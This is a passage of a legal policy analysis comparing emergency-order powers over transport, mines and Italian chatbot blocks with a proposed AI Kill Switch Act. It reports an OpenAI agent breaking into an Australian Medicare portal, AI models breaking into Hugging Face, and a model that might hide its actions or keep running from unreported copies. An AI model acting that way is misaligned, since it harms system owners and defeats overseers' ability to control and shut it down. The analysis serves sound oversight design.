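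Most of this evidence still comes from the companies, so its value depends on whether TSA follows it up. The department's inspector general examined TSA's handling of the two 2021 directives and concluded that it had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time (DHS OIG, 2023). Several critical operators had missed one or more requirements of the second directive, according to HSToday, a news site that summarised the audit. TSA had sent warning notices and agreed action plans with operators, but it could not easily identify which requirements remained unmet. It had also failed to follow up the operators' own assessments of their security.

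The auditors blamed the failure on the lack of standard procedures and a formal tracking system. TSA was dealing with only about 100 pipeline systems, so the workload hardly explains it. TSA needed a routine for checking what it received, like the one CISA had for the Cisco reports. The auditors recommended a tracking system, follow-up inspections and a permanent rule, and TSA agreed to all three.

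### Can an emergency last for years?

TSA's first two cybersecurity directives for railways, issued in December 2021, required passenger and freight companies to report incidents, according to *TSA Rail Cybersecurity Directives Show Increasing Government Regulation of Critical Infrastructure* (2021). In October 2022 TSA added a directive requiring technical defences, and has reissued it every year. The later versions apply to freight railways with annual revenue of at least $900 million, to those carrying dangerous materials such as explosives, and to lines the military would need in a war.

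Two companies in the CN railway group challenged the May 2024, July 2024 and May 2025 versions. They argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event, like a fire or a flood, so a permanent threat of hacking cannot be one. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, two railway associations supported them. The associations accepted that TSA could use the power when it had to act immediately, but said the agency had shown no emergency that justified continuous renewal. Nine states also supported the railways in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024).

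The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the challenge on August 21, 2025, in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. The judges agreed that the railways' definition had "intuitive appeal", but they relied on the wording of the statute, which requires only that the administrator has determined that a directive must issue immediately. They added that "long-lasting emergencies are nothing new", because presidents have renewed one concerning Iran every year since 1995. TSA had also updated its intelligence for each new version, and the Board had repeatedly ratified the directives.

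The court also rejected the railways' argument about cost. The statute requires TSA to weigh costs only when it issues a regulation, and the court held that a security directive is not one. TSA can therefore avoid weighing costs by renewing a directive instead of writing a rule. TSA had estimated that a permanent programme would cost the freight rail industry about $100 million a year, much of which companies were already spending to comply with the directives.

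The court's reading of the statute is sound because Congress left the decision to the administrator and set no limit on renewals. The court explains less well why TSA still had to skip public comment in the third year. A threat can stay urgent for years, but TSA knew when each directive would expire and had up to a year to publish a draft of the next one. It had time to consult pipeline companies in 2022, but a private consultation, unlike ordinary rulemaking, does not oblige an agency to answer objections in public.

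Ratification was also a weaker safeguard than it appeared. The May 2025 rail directive needed the Board's approval by August 1, but the public record did not show whether the Board had approved it. The judges presumed that it had, because neither side had told them otherwise. They noted that the department had taken six months to publish an earlier ratification. Companies should be able to find out whether a directive they have to obey has lapsed.

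A second appeals court avoided the question of ratification. In August 2022 TSA proposed cybersecurity requirements for large airports, received hundreds of comments and withdrew the proposal. In March 2023 it used an emergency measure under its airport regulations to impose much the same requirements. Spokane's airport authority sued, arguing among other things that the Board had never ratified the measure. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the requirements in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*, but refused to consider that argument because nobody had raised it with TSA first. A company that receives an emergency order under this law therefore needs to submit every legal objection to the agency in writing, even if it expects the agency to ignore them.

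In August 2025 the same court ruled against TSA, according to the blog Notice & Comment. It held that TSA, which had consulted only airport operators, should have let the general public comment on a rule about screening airport workers.

A law could allow one or two renewals and then require public rulemaking. The AI Kill Switch Act offers less protection than the TSA statute on this point, since its orders have no expiry date and no board has to ratify them. An AI provider whose main model is offline would have a strong reason to sue, but a court might defer to the department's judgement about national security, as the judges did in the railway case.

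### The permanent rule in 2026

TSA told the inspector general that it aimed to publish a final rule by September 2024. That November, it published only a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024). Comments closed in February 2025, and the judges in the railway case took this as a sign that a permanent rule was near. Ten months after their decision, the Congressional Research Service reported that TSA still had not finished the rule. By then, TSA had issued more than twenty further cybersecurity directives to the pipeline and rail industries.

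The proposed rule would cover about 293 operators: 115 pipeline systems and facilities, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. Most would need a cybersecurity programme approved by TSA, while the bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. Operators would have 24 hours to report an incident, twice as long as the first pipeline directive allowed. TSA expects the rule to cost $2.14 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service thinks President Trump's instruction to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule.

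TSA still relies on the temporary system. In a January filing, TSA (2026) said the pipeline directives were still necessary. In September it asked the White House budget office to approve further collection of companies' security information, according to TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026).

### Ordering a result or a method

TSA's second directive had problems because it prescribed methods for equipment that differed between companies. CISA had better reason to dictate exact commands for the Cisco firewalls, since agencies were using the same few products.

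AI providers are more like pipeline companies in this respect. Each runs its models on its own mix of clouds, chips and internal tools, and an official is unlikely to know which process to stop first. If a provider has two hours to comply, the order should state a result that someone can test, for example that no machine run by the provider or its partners produces outputs from the model after 7 p.m. The engineers can then choose the quickest safe way to achieve it. The order should be more prescriptive about evidence and list what the engineers must copy before they cut the power.

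Letting companies choose their methods also takes time that an emergency does not allow. Pipeline operators had 90 days to write their plans, and TSA had no deadline for approving them. An AI provider would have to write its shutdown plan and get an agency's approval before any emergency arose. The order could then name the model and the hour by which the provider must carry out the plan. If a step proved impossible, the provider could tell the agency immediately and propose an alternative, as the first pipeline directive required.

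## Immediate orders and evidence rules in aviation and mining

Emergency orders in aviation get a more independent review than TSA's directives get from the board that ratifies them. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds a pilot or an airline without warning, a judge at a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can rule within days on whether the emergency justified grounding them immediately. Mining also has an independent review commission. In both industries the duty to preserve evidence begins with the accident, so investigators do not depend on an official issuing an order in time.

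### Grounding a pilot or an airline

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations need FAA certificates to work. The agency must normally tell a certificate holder the charges and let the holder respond before it suspends or revokes the certificate, but section 44709 of the U.S. Code's *Transportation* title makes an exception for emergencies. An emergency order takes effect immediately, and the holder must surrender the certificate even while appealing, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

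The FAA has used this power often. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 3,742 emergency orders in cases that closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, about 18% of all FAA actions against certificates. More than three-quarters of these cases ended in a suspension or revocation. In fewer than 5%, the FAA found no violation or too little evidence and dropped the case. GAO's earlier *Aviation Safety* (1991) looked at 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators, five of which ended in a reversal or a lesser penalty.

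The FAA usually had a case, but it was often slow for an agency claiming an emergency. In half the cases, it issued the order more than about four months after learning of the violation, and sometimes more than two years after. Meanwhile, the certificate holder could keep flying or repairing aircraft. One reason the FAA used emergency orders despite such delays is a policy it adopted in 1990, that anyone who proves unqualified should generally lose the certificate at once and not after a long appeal. *Acting unethically?*, from the pilots' association AOPA, alleges another reason, that the FAA lets investigations drag on for months or years and then seeks an emergency revocation to get around a rule against stale charges.

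### The independent review

The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that before April 2000, no administrative body could review the FAA's claim that an emergency existed. Congress created a way to review such claims after the FAA took away the medical certificate of Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot whom independent doctors had found fit to fly.

The holder now has two days to petition the NTSB, and the FAA has two days to reply. A judge then rules without a hearing, within five days of receiving the petition. If the judge grants the petition, the holder can work until the appeal ends. Neither side can appeal the judge's ruling, because the NTSB decided that five days left no room for a second review. The appeal against the order itself continues separately and quickly. The table compares this timetable, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*,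 with the one in the bill before the U.S. Congress.

| | FAA emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contest the emergency | 2 days, not counting weekends and holidays | 48 hours |
| Who decides | A judge at the NTSB | The department that issued the order |
| Time to decide | 5 days, not counting weekends and holidays | 5 days |
| If nobody answers | The judge must rule in writing | Silence counts as refusal |
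| Hearing on the evidence | Within 30 days of the appeal | None |
| What must happen within 60 days | The NTSB finishes the whole case | The company files in court |

In aviation, the reviewer must decide within 60 days, whereas the bill gives the company 60 days to file its case, so an AI provider could file on the last day and then wait months for a decision.

Excluding weekends can add days to the process. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12. Under the aviation rules, the company could have petitioned as late as Tuesday, June 16, and the judge would then have had until June 24, because June 19 was a federal holiday. The bill's 48 hours would have run out on Sunday evening. A company that loses revenue every hour would presumably file sooner, but five working days would still be a long wait for the judge's decision.

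### Why the petitions rarely succeed

The best count, in AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, runs only to October 2000. None of the first 24 petitioners had won a suspension of the FAA's order. The NTSB rejected six petitions for procedural faults, such as a missing copy of the order, and the other 18 on their substance. William Fowler, the chief judge who heard all 24, told the article's author that it would be hard to think of any circumstances that would justify a suspension. Later evidence is similar but less precise. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), a proposal that summarises public comments, reports one FAA supporter's comment that the NTSB had upheld the agency's emergency decisions in the vast majority of cases.

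The petitions fail mainly because the judge has to assume the FAA's factual allegations are true. In 2000 the FAA suspended the certificate of a Continental Airlines dispatcher named Baird because her college's records did not show enough hours of training. She had sent the agency certified proof of the missing training five months earlier and received no reply. Judge Fowler called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, since he had to accept the FAA's claim that nobody could prove her qualified. He also ruled that "emergency" can mean a serious matter as well as an urgent one, and so let the FAA ground a pilot over violations 17 months old.

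When the NTSB reconsidered its rules, the FAA argued that a judge can't investigate facts in five days and that the holder soon gets a full hearing. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win, as a party seeking an injunction must. MMO Legal Services, a law firm, suggested that the FAA swear to its allegations and that the holder have a chance to rebut them. NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, reported that the NTSB kept its assumption. But the current rules let both sides submit affidavits and records about whether the emergency was justified.

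The FAA's argument is strong when a pilot has been flying drunk, but much weaker when the dispute is entirely about the facts. In the June dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak, a judge who had to assume the government was right would almost certainly have left the order in force. The law firm's proposal would suit AI better, because a provider can run the same prompts on rival models and submit the results within a day or two.

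The full appeal offers more protection. In 2009 the NTSB found that the FAA's case for an emergency revocation against the air carrier Air Trek was unsupported, and it later awarded the company legal fees. But appeals depend on a small staff, and the NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges* lists only three judges and a vacancy. When government funding lapsed on October 1, 2025, the agency furloughed all its judges and could not hold even emergency hearings, according to the NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025). A law for AI providers could avoid this problem by naming a substitute reviewer, or by letting an order expire if nobody is available to review it.

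### Closing a mine

A federal inspector who finds an "imminent danger" in a mine must order everyone out of the affected area, except people such as those needed to remove the danger. The U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title requires the inspector to sign a written order that describes the danger in detail and specifies the area. By Anthropic's account, the June letter had no such description. A mine order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone, while an order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no clear end.

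Mining law is harsher than aviation law in that neither the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) nor a court may suspend an order while it is under review. The operator or the miners' representative has 30 days to ask the commission to cancel or change the order. Miners could die if a judge suspended an order that was needed, and an operator can often end the order sooner by fixing the problem, for example by ventilating a tunnel full of methane. An AI provider may have no comparable way to show that its model has become safe, so a ban on suspending orders during review would harm it much more.

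The law requires a slower procedure when a condition is not yet an imminent danger but may well become one, and existing technology can't fix it. The inspector issues a notice, and the government then investigates and offers a public hearing before it orders anyone out. The same division would work for AI. An agency could immediately stop a model that was attacking someone's computers, but would have to hold a hearing first if it was worried only about what the model might be able to do.

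The commission has cancelled orders that applied the definition of imminent danger too broadly. One order, in a case about Utah Power & Light (FMSHRC, 1991), concerned large diesel vehicles whose drivers had serious blind spots. The mine had reduced the risk with lighting and traffic rules, and the commission held that an imminent danger must be impending, not just a hazard that might cause an accident some day. In another case that year, FMSHRC (1991) rejected an order over methane that had not reached an explosive level. The case numbers suggest that both challenges began in 1990 and took about a year to resolve. An independent reviewer can hold inspectors to the legal definition, but without deadlines like the NTSB's, its decision may come far too late to help the company.

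### Preserving the scene

An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain serious incidents even if they cause no injuries, such as a fire in flight. It must preserve the wreckage, cargo, mail and all records, including the flight and voice recorders, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, anyone who moves the wreckage before then may do so only for three purposes:

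- to free people who are injured or trapped
- to protect the wreckage from further damage
- to protect the public from injury

Anyone who has to move aircraft wreckage after an accident must, if possible, sketch and photograph its original position. The operator must keep its internal documents about the accident until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) permits otherwise. Because the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage, the Federal Aviation Administration does not control evidence that might show its own order or oversight was wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep the evidence and the department that issued the order would check it.

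Mine operators must act even faster, calling the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) within 15 minutes of when they know, or should know, of a death, a potentially fatal injury or entrapment, or any other accident. If MSHA decides to investigate, it must start within 24 hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Investigation, Preservation of Evidence* bars the operator from altering the site until all investigations are complete, unless MSHA's district manager agrees. The operator doesn't need this permission to rescue or recover people, deal with an imminent danger or save equipment from destruction. Section 103(k) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act also lets an inspector at the scene issue safety orders and requires the operator to get approval for its plan to return the area to normal.

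The commission enforces the notice rule strictly. After the explosion at the Sago coal mine in 2006, staff went to help fellow miners before calling MSHA. According to Fisher Phillips' *Commission Decides Sago Mine Case Accident Reporting Requirements*, the commission sympathised and did not treat the delay as an aggravated failure, but still applied a rigid reporting standard. The law firm advises operators to learn the rules beforehand, because 15 minutes is too short to look them up.

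A death in a mine is usually obvious, but a model may hide what it has done, so a 15-minute deadline would be too short for many AI incidents. But a provider could report an incident by phone within hours of discovering it and send details later, as pipeline companies do, instead of taking the 15 days the bill allows. It could stop automatic deletion at the same time.

That step is more urgent for a provider than for a mine because a provider's logs expire on a schedule, while wreckage and collapsed tunnels mostly stay where they are. Cockpit voice recorders present a small version of this problem in aviation because they record over old sound. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the recorder in time, and investigators lost the recording of the accident.

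An AI model can be copied, unlike a crash site or a mine. Preserving a crash site means keeping everyone but investigators away from it, but an AI provider can set aside an exact copy of the weights and logs, then repair the model and return it to service while investigators study the copy. Copying also creates a risk that mines don't have, because a model can keep running from a copy that nobody has reported. An order that merely protects the "scene" would therefore be too vague for an AI provider, and should name the files to keep and the copies to stop.

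### When the Constitution allows action before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without "due process of law", which usually means a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it let city inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, it told courts to weigh three factors. The first is the private interest at stake, the second is the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the third is the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

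The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld officials' power to order an immediate stop to surface mining. The Court did so because swift action was necessary to protect health and safety, objective criteria limited the officials' discretion, and operators had a prompt hearing and access to a court afterwards. It also held that a lower court was wrong to require officials to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of five days. The mine operators had sued before anyone enforced the law against them, so a company could still argue that officials misused such a power in its own case.

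A shutdown would easily meet the first condition if the model were breaking into other companies' computers at the time, but less easily if officials feared a capability they had known about for weeks. For the second condition, the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are objective, but its loose definition of lost control might not be. The June letter was weaker than the bill on this condition because it wasn't based on any published criteria.

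The bill is most vulnerable on the third condition. The appeals court that would review an order normally works from a written record and does not hear witnesses. The operators in *Hodel* also had an administrative hearing. A hearing before an independent judge within 30 days, as in aviation, would make the bill fairer and easier to defend.

Free speech protections could raise the legal standard for emergency orders. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models write, largely because of the rights of the people who use them. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If higher courts agree with the scholars, an order restricting a model's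 output may need more safeguards than a later appeal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case, whereas the bill leaves it to the company to sue. An order to stop a model from attacking servers would be easier to defend because it targets conduct.

A claim for compensation looks weaker. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but a federal court in Tennessee held in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980) that imposing extra expense on coal operators was not a taking. Shutting down a company's main product would cost it far more, but courts have rarely ordered payment for temporary safety measures. Air Trek recovered its legal fees under a separate law that excludes large companies. A big AI provider that lost weeks of revenue to a mistaken order would probably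 recover none of it, so an early stay would help the company much more than winning months later.

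## Australia's power to direct companies during a cyber incident

Australia's government can, as a last resort, carry out emergency work itself, whereas American agencies that issue emergency orders mostly rely on the company to do it. Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the government order a company to provide information or to act, or send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* created these powers for serious cyber incidents. A later amending Act (Australian Government, 2024) widened them, so the government could now also give directions after a fire or flood at a data centre.

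The power did not help when an OpenAI agent broke into a government Medicare portal in June 2026. Officials did not learn of the breach until September, and the Act probably did not cover the portal or OpenAI's servers.

### Conditions for any direction

The head of the Department of Home Affairs applies for an authorisation, and the home affairs minister must decide personally. The minister must be satisfied that:

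- an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent
- it has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset, such as a large electricity network or a hospital with an intensive care unit
- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security
- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response

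A declared national emergency can take the place of the third condition. Because an imminent incident is enough, the minister can act before any damage occurs.

An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and any direction based on it ends by then. The minister can issue a new authorisation in the same terms, but must first consider how many have already been issued. This is a weak limit because the minister can still renew after doing so.

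### From information to intervention

| | Information direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra condition | The company seems to have useful information | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | The same, and an action direction would not work; cyber incidents only |
| Who must agree | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister, prime minister and defence minister |
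| Consultation | Required, with no set period | 24 hours to comment on a draft | 24 hours to comment on a draft |
| Maximum penalty | 150 penalty units | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both | 150 penalty units for refusing access or help |
| Protection from claims for damages | None stated | For complying in good faith | For helping in good faith |

The company's engineers have a day to point out that an order would break something. The government can skip this consultation if the delay would defeat the order's purpose.

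A company can't withhold information just because it might be incriminating. In return, the government generally can't use that information as evidence against the company, which gives the company less reason to hide its mistakes.

An action direction can require a company to do almost anything except launch a counterattack, provided the step is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. When judging proportionality, the minister must consider the effect on the company's activities and on the asset, an assessment the AI Kill Switch Act would not require. The Australian protection from damages also extends to a company's contractors, so it would probably cover a partner cloud company that cut off a model on the AI provider's instructions.

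The fines are small. A penalty unit was worth A$330 in 2025, and courts can generally fine a company up to five times the stated amount. On those figures, the maximum fine for a company that ignores an action direction would be A$198,000, compared with US$20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The two-year prison sentence matters only if prosecutors charge individuals. The threat of intervention probably puts more pressure on a large company than the fine does.

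During an intervention, ASD can analyse and alter computers, install programs, copy or delete data, disconnect machines and take them away. Its staff can demand entry to business premises, and police can use reasonable force against property but not against people.

The Act covers evidence in less detail. An action direction could forbid a company to delete its logs, but the ban would lapse after 20 days unless the minister renewed it. ASD does not have to copy a system before changing it. The department also can't use an action direction to demand information, so it would have to ask separately for confirmation that the company had complied.

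### The objection to outsiders

Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other large technology companies objected to the intervention power while Parliament was considering it. They were mainly concerned that government staff who did not know a company's systems could make an incident worse. A cloud service shares machines among many customers, so a change meant to protect one customer can interrupt service for others. The company's engineers would also have to explain the system to government staff during the emergency.

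The government replied that it would intervene only as a last resort. The Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* (2020) argued that infrastructure had become so interconnected that one disruption could cascade across the economy. The Act makes intervention a last resort by allowing it only if the company has failed or refused to respond and ordering it to act would not be enough.

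This addresses concerns about how often the government would intervene, but not about how safely it would do so. If the company has refused to cooperate, its engineers may be little help when ASD arrives. The minister must consider how the intervention would affect the asset, but does not need an independent engineer's opinion. Outsiders would also be far less familiar with an AI provider's systems than with the Cisco firewalls, where one wrong key could cause a crash. ASD could reduce the danger by disconnecting machines but leaving them running, as CISA told agencies to do.

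If something went wrong, the company couldn't recover damages from the ASD staff responsible, because the Act protects them. The Act's compensation clause covers property that the government acquires, which may not include lost revenue or a damaged system.

### Reports and monitoring software

The Act also requires operators of many critical assets to report cyber incidents, by default to ASD. They have 12 hours from becoming aware of an incident that has materially disrupted essential goods or services, and 72 hours for other incidents that are affecting the asset or probably will. They can report by phone first, then send a written record.

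The minister can privately declare the most important assets "systems of national significance". The department can then require their operators to send regular technical reports to ASD. If an operator isn't technically capable of producing the reports, the department can make it install software that sends the information to ASD automatically. Each notice lasts up to 12 months, and the department can renew it.

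The software is not allowed to collect personal information, so it probably could not transmit users' chatbot conversations, but it could report machine load and errors. If ASD already had months of this telemetry when it ordered a shutdown, it could see whether activity on those machines had fallen as the company claimed. ASD would not see a copy of the model running on machines without the software.

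### Oversight and use

A company has limited ways to challenge a direction. The 2021 amendment excluded decisions under Part 3A from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the usual route for challenging federal officials' decisions. The Constitution still lets a company go to the High Court, but a direction may reach its 20-day limit before the court rules.

The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees what ASD does and receives a copy of each authorisation within 48 hours, according to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government assistance*. Within three months of an intervention, ASD must report to ministers on what it did and how well that worked. The department must also describe every direction to Parliament's intelligence committee, but the Act sets no deadline.

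There is no well-known case of a minister using Part 3A. The department's annual report must state how many authorisations were given for each step, but it need not name the companies, and secrecy rules might prevent a company from announcing that it had received a direction. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre notes that companies can always ask the government for help, which probably makes compulsion rare.

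### Which AI providers the Act reaches

The Act covers 11 sectors of the economy. One of them, data storage or processing, includes any commercial data processing service that uses computers, which is broad enough to cover a hosted AI model. Most of the duties apply only to critical infrastructure, a category that includes far fewer services.

A data centre is critical if its operator knows that it mainly handles "business critical data" for governments or for other critical infrastructure. Such data include personal information about at least 20,000 people. A centre that mainly stores records for a major bank would qualify, but one that runs a general-purpose chatbot for the public probably would not. Servers outside Australia do not count as critical infrastructure, which excludes the machines in the United States on which OpenAI and Anthropic run their models.

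The minister might still be able to direct these companies. Once an incident affects anyone's critical asset, the minister can also authorise directions about other assets in the 11 sectors. If an AI agent were attacking an Australian power network, the minister could arguably order its provider to stop it. The Act applies outside Australia and excludes foreign assets only from the critical category. But it defines the sectors as parts of "the Australian economy", and a foreign provider could argue that its servers in Virginia are not part of that economy.

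Even if such an order were lawful, ASD could not send staff into an American data centre without American consent. Australia would therefore have only the small fines to use when a model is hosted abroad, without the intervention power that makes the rest of the scheme credible.

### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme, is responsible for the portal. OpenAI told the agency it had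 found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 10 it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and no one noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
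| Internal record to email | At least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI said it had planned to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). But Services Australia was slow too. Bot Mutiny reports that it did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, although the company had offered a briefing in its email.

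The 12- and 72-hour deadlines did not help because they bind the operator of the affected asset, not the company whose software attacked it. The portal was probably exempt anyway, since the Act excludes assets owned by the federal government unless the minister has specifically included them. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, the government would have known at least 26 days earlier. The government still would not have known during the first weeks, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Only closer monitoring of running agents would have shortened that initial delay.

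The nine-day delay after the email is the easiest problem to fix. Services Australia needed an emergency contact that someone monitored at all hours. By September, though, no attack was under way for a direction under Part 3A to stop.

### Plans for a new law

The government commissioned a rapid review by several agencies and on November 10 accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but it did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering such reporting, and the reporting deadline is still undecided.

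Other plans are firmer. The government will set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the new laws might also tighten oversight of data centres.

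The review also requested options for a "failure to prevent" offence. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and hacking offences usually require intent, so prosecutors might find it hard to charge a company over what its agent did. Such an offence could make the company liable for inadequate precautions instead.

If Parliament also wants the regulator to be able to stop a model, it could borrow Part 3A's expiry date for orders and its duty to weigh the harm an order could do. It would need much larger fines, because the companies most likely to receive such an order keep their main servers where ASD cannot go.

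## Italy's blocks on chatbots and the EU's powers over AI models

Italy, like Australia, has dealt with AI providers whose servers are abroad. Its data protection authority, the Garante, issued urgent orders against ChatGPT in March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and both orders took effect on receipt. The procedure under the European Union's AI Act is slower. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to take an AI model off the EU market, but it would normally request information, test the model and talk to the company first.

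### The order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an order against OpenAI without convening the authority's other members. The Garante's internal rules allow this in urgent cases, but the order would have lapsed unless the members ratified it at a meeting within 30 days. They ratified it on April 8.

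The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, and did not check that users were at least 13. The Garante also found that ChatGPT produced false information about people.

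The order did not explain why these problems had become urgent. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and Diffchecker's translation of the *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* does not mention the bug.

OpenAI had to comply with the limit as soon as it received the order. It had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the allegations. If it disobeyed, it risked criminal penalties and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to appeal to a court. The order did not require it to preserve anything.

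### What OpenAI switched off

The Garante had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Bollettino ADAPT (2023) pointed out that this was not an order to block the chatbot, but OpenAI could hardly run it for people in Italy without processing what they typed. Anthropic's full shutdown in June 2026 was a similar choice.

ChatGPT stayed available in Italy until the evening of March 31, according to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). Visitors then saw a notice that OpenAI had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante", as Business Standard reported. OpenAI refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a subscription in March and paused renewals so that customers would not pay while the service was disabled.

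Anyone in Italy could confirm the block by opening the website. But OpenAI identified Italian users by IP address, so people who appeared to connect from another country could still get in, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI geoblocks ChatGPT in Italy*. Users on OpenAI's forum reported in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* that the company's API and Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, were still running. The March order referred only to data processed through ChatGPT, but in April the Garante described the API as a version of the service, so it may have meant the order to cover more than OpenAI switched off.

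The block also did not address much of the original complaint. The Garante was worried about data that OpenAI had already used for training, including data about Italians who had never opened ChatGPT. Turning away new users did not remove that data from the model, which kept running in other countries. An outsider also could not tell whether OpenAI had stopped using its stored Italian conversations.

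### The conditions for return

On April 3 OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its executives spoke to the authority by video two days later. On April 11 the authority set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Explain its use of personal data on its website and during sign-up; let people object to that use and have false information corrected or deleted; stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training; ask users their age |
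| May 15 | Run an information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites, with content agreed with the Garante |
| May 31 | Submit a plan for verifying ages, to begin by September 30 |

The Garante's suspension of its March order was to take effect once OpenAI met the conditions due by April 30, so the company knew exactly what would end the restriction. OpenAI wrote on April 28 that it had met them, and Fortune (2023) reported ChatGPT's return to Italy the same day. The interruption had lasted four weeks.

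OpenAI's letter answered the conditions point by point, which is more than the AI Kill Switch Act would require of a confirmation. Most of the changes were also visible on OpenAI's website, so the Garante could check them itself. Some of the changes were modest. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime it offered them a form and an email address for requests. Its age check relied on whatever date of birth a new user typed in.

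The conditions due after the service returned caused more trouble. On May 15 OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. Three days later the Garante objected that the company had not agreed the campaign with it first, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, but the Garante considered these inadequate too. The Garante could have imposed a new urgent limit, but a dispute over advertising would have been a weak reason to block the service throughout Italy again.

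### The fine and the Rome court

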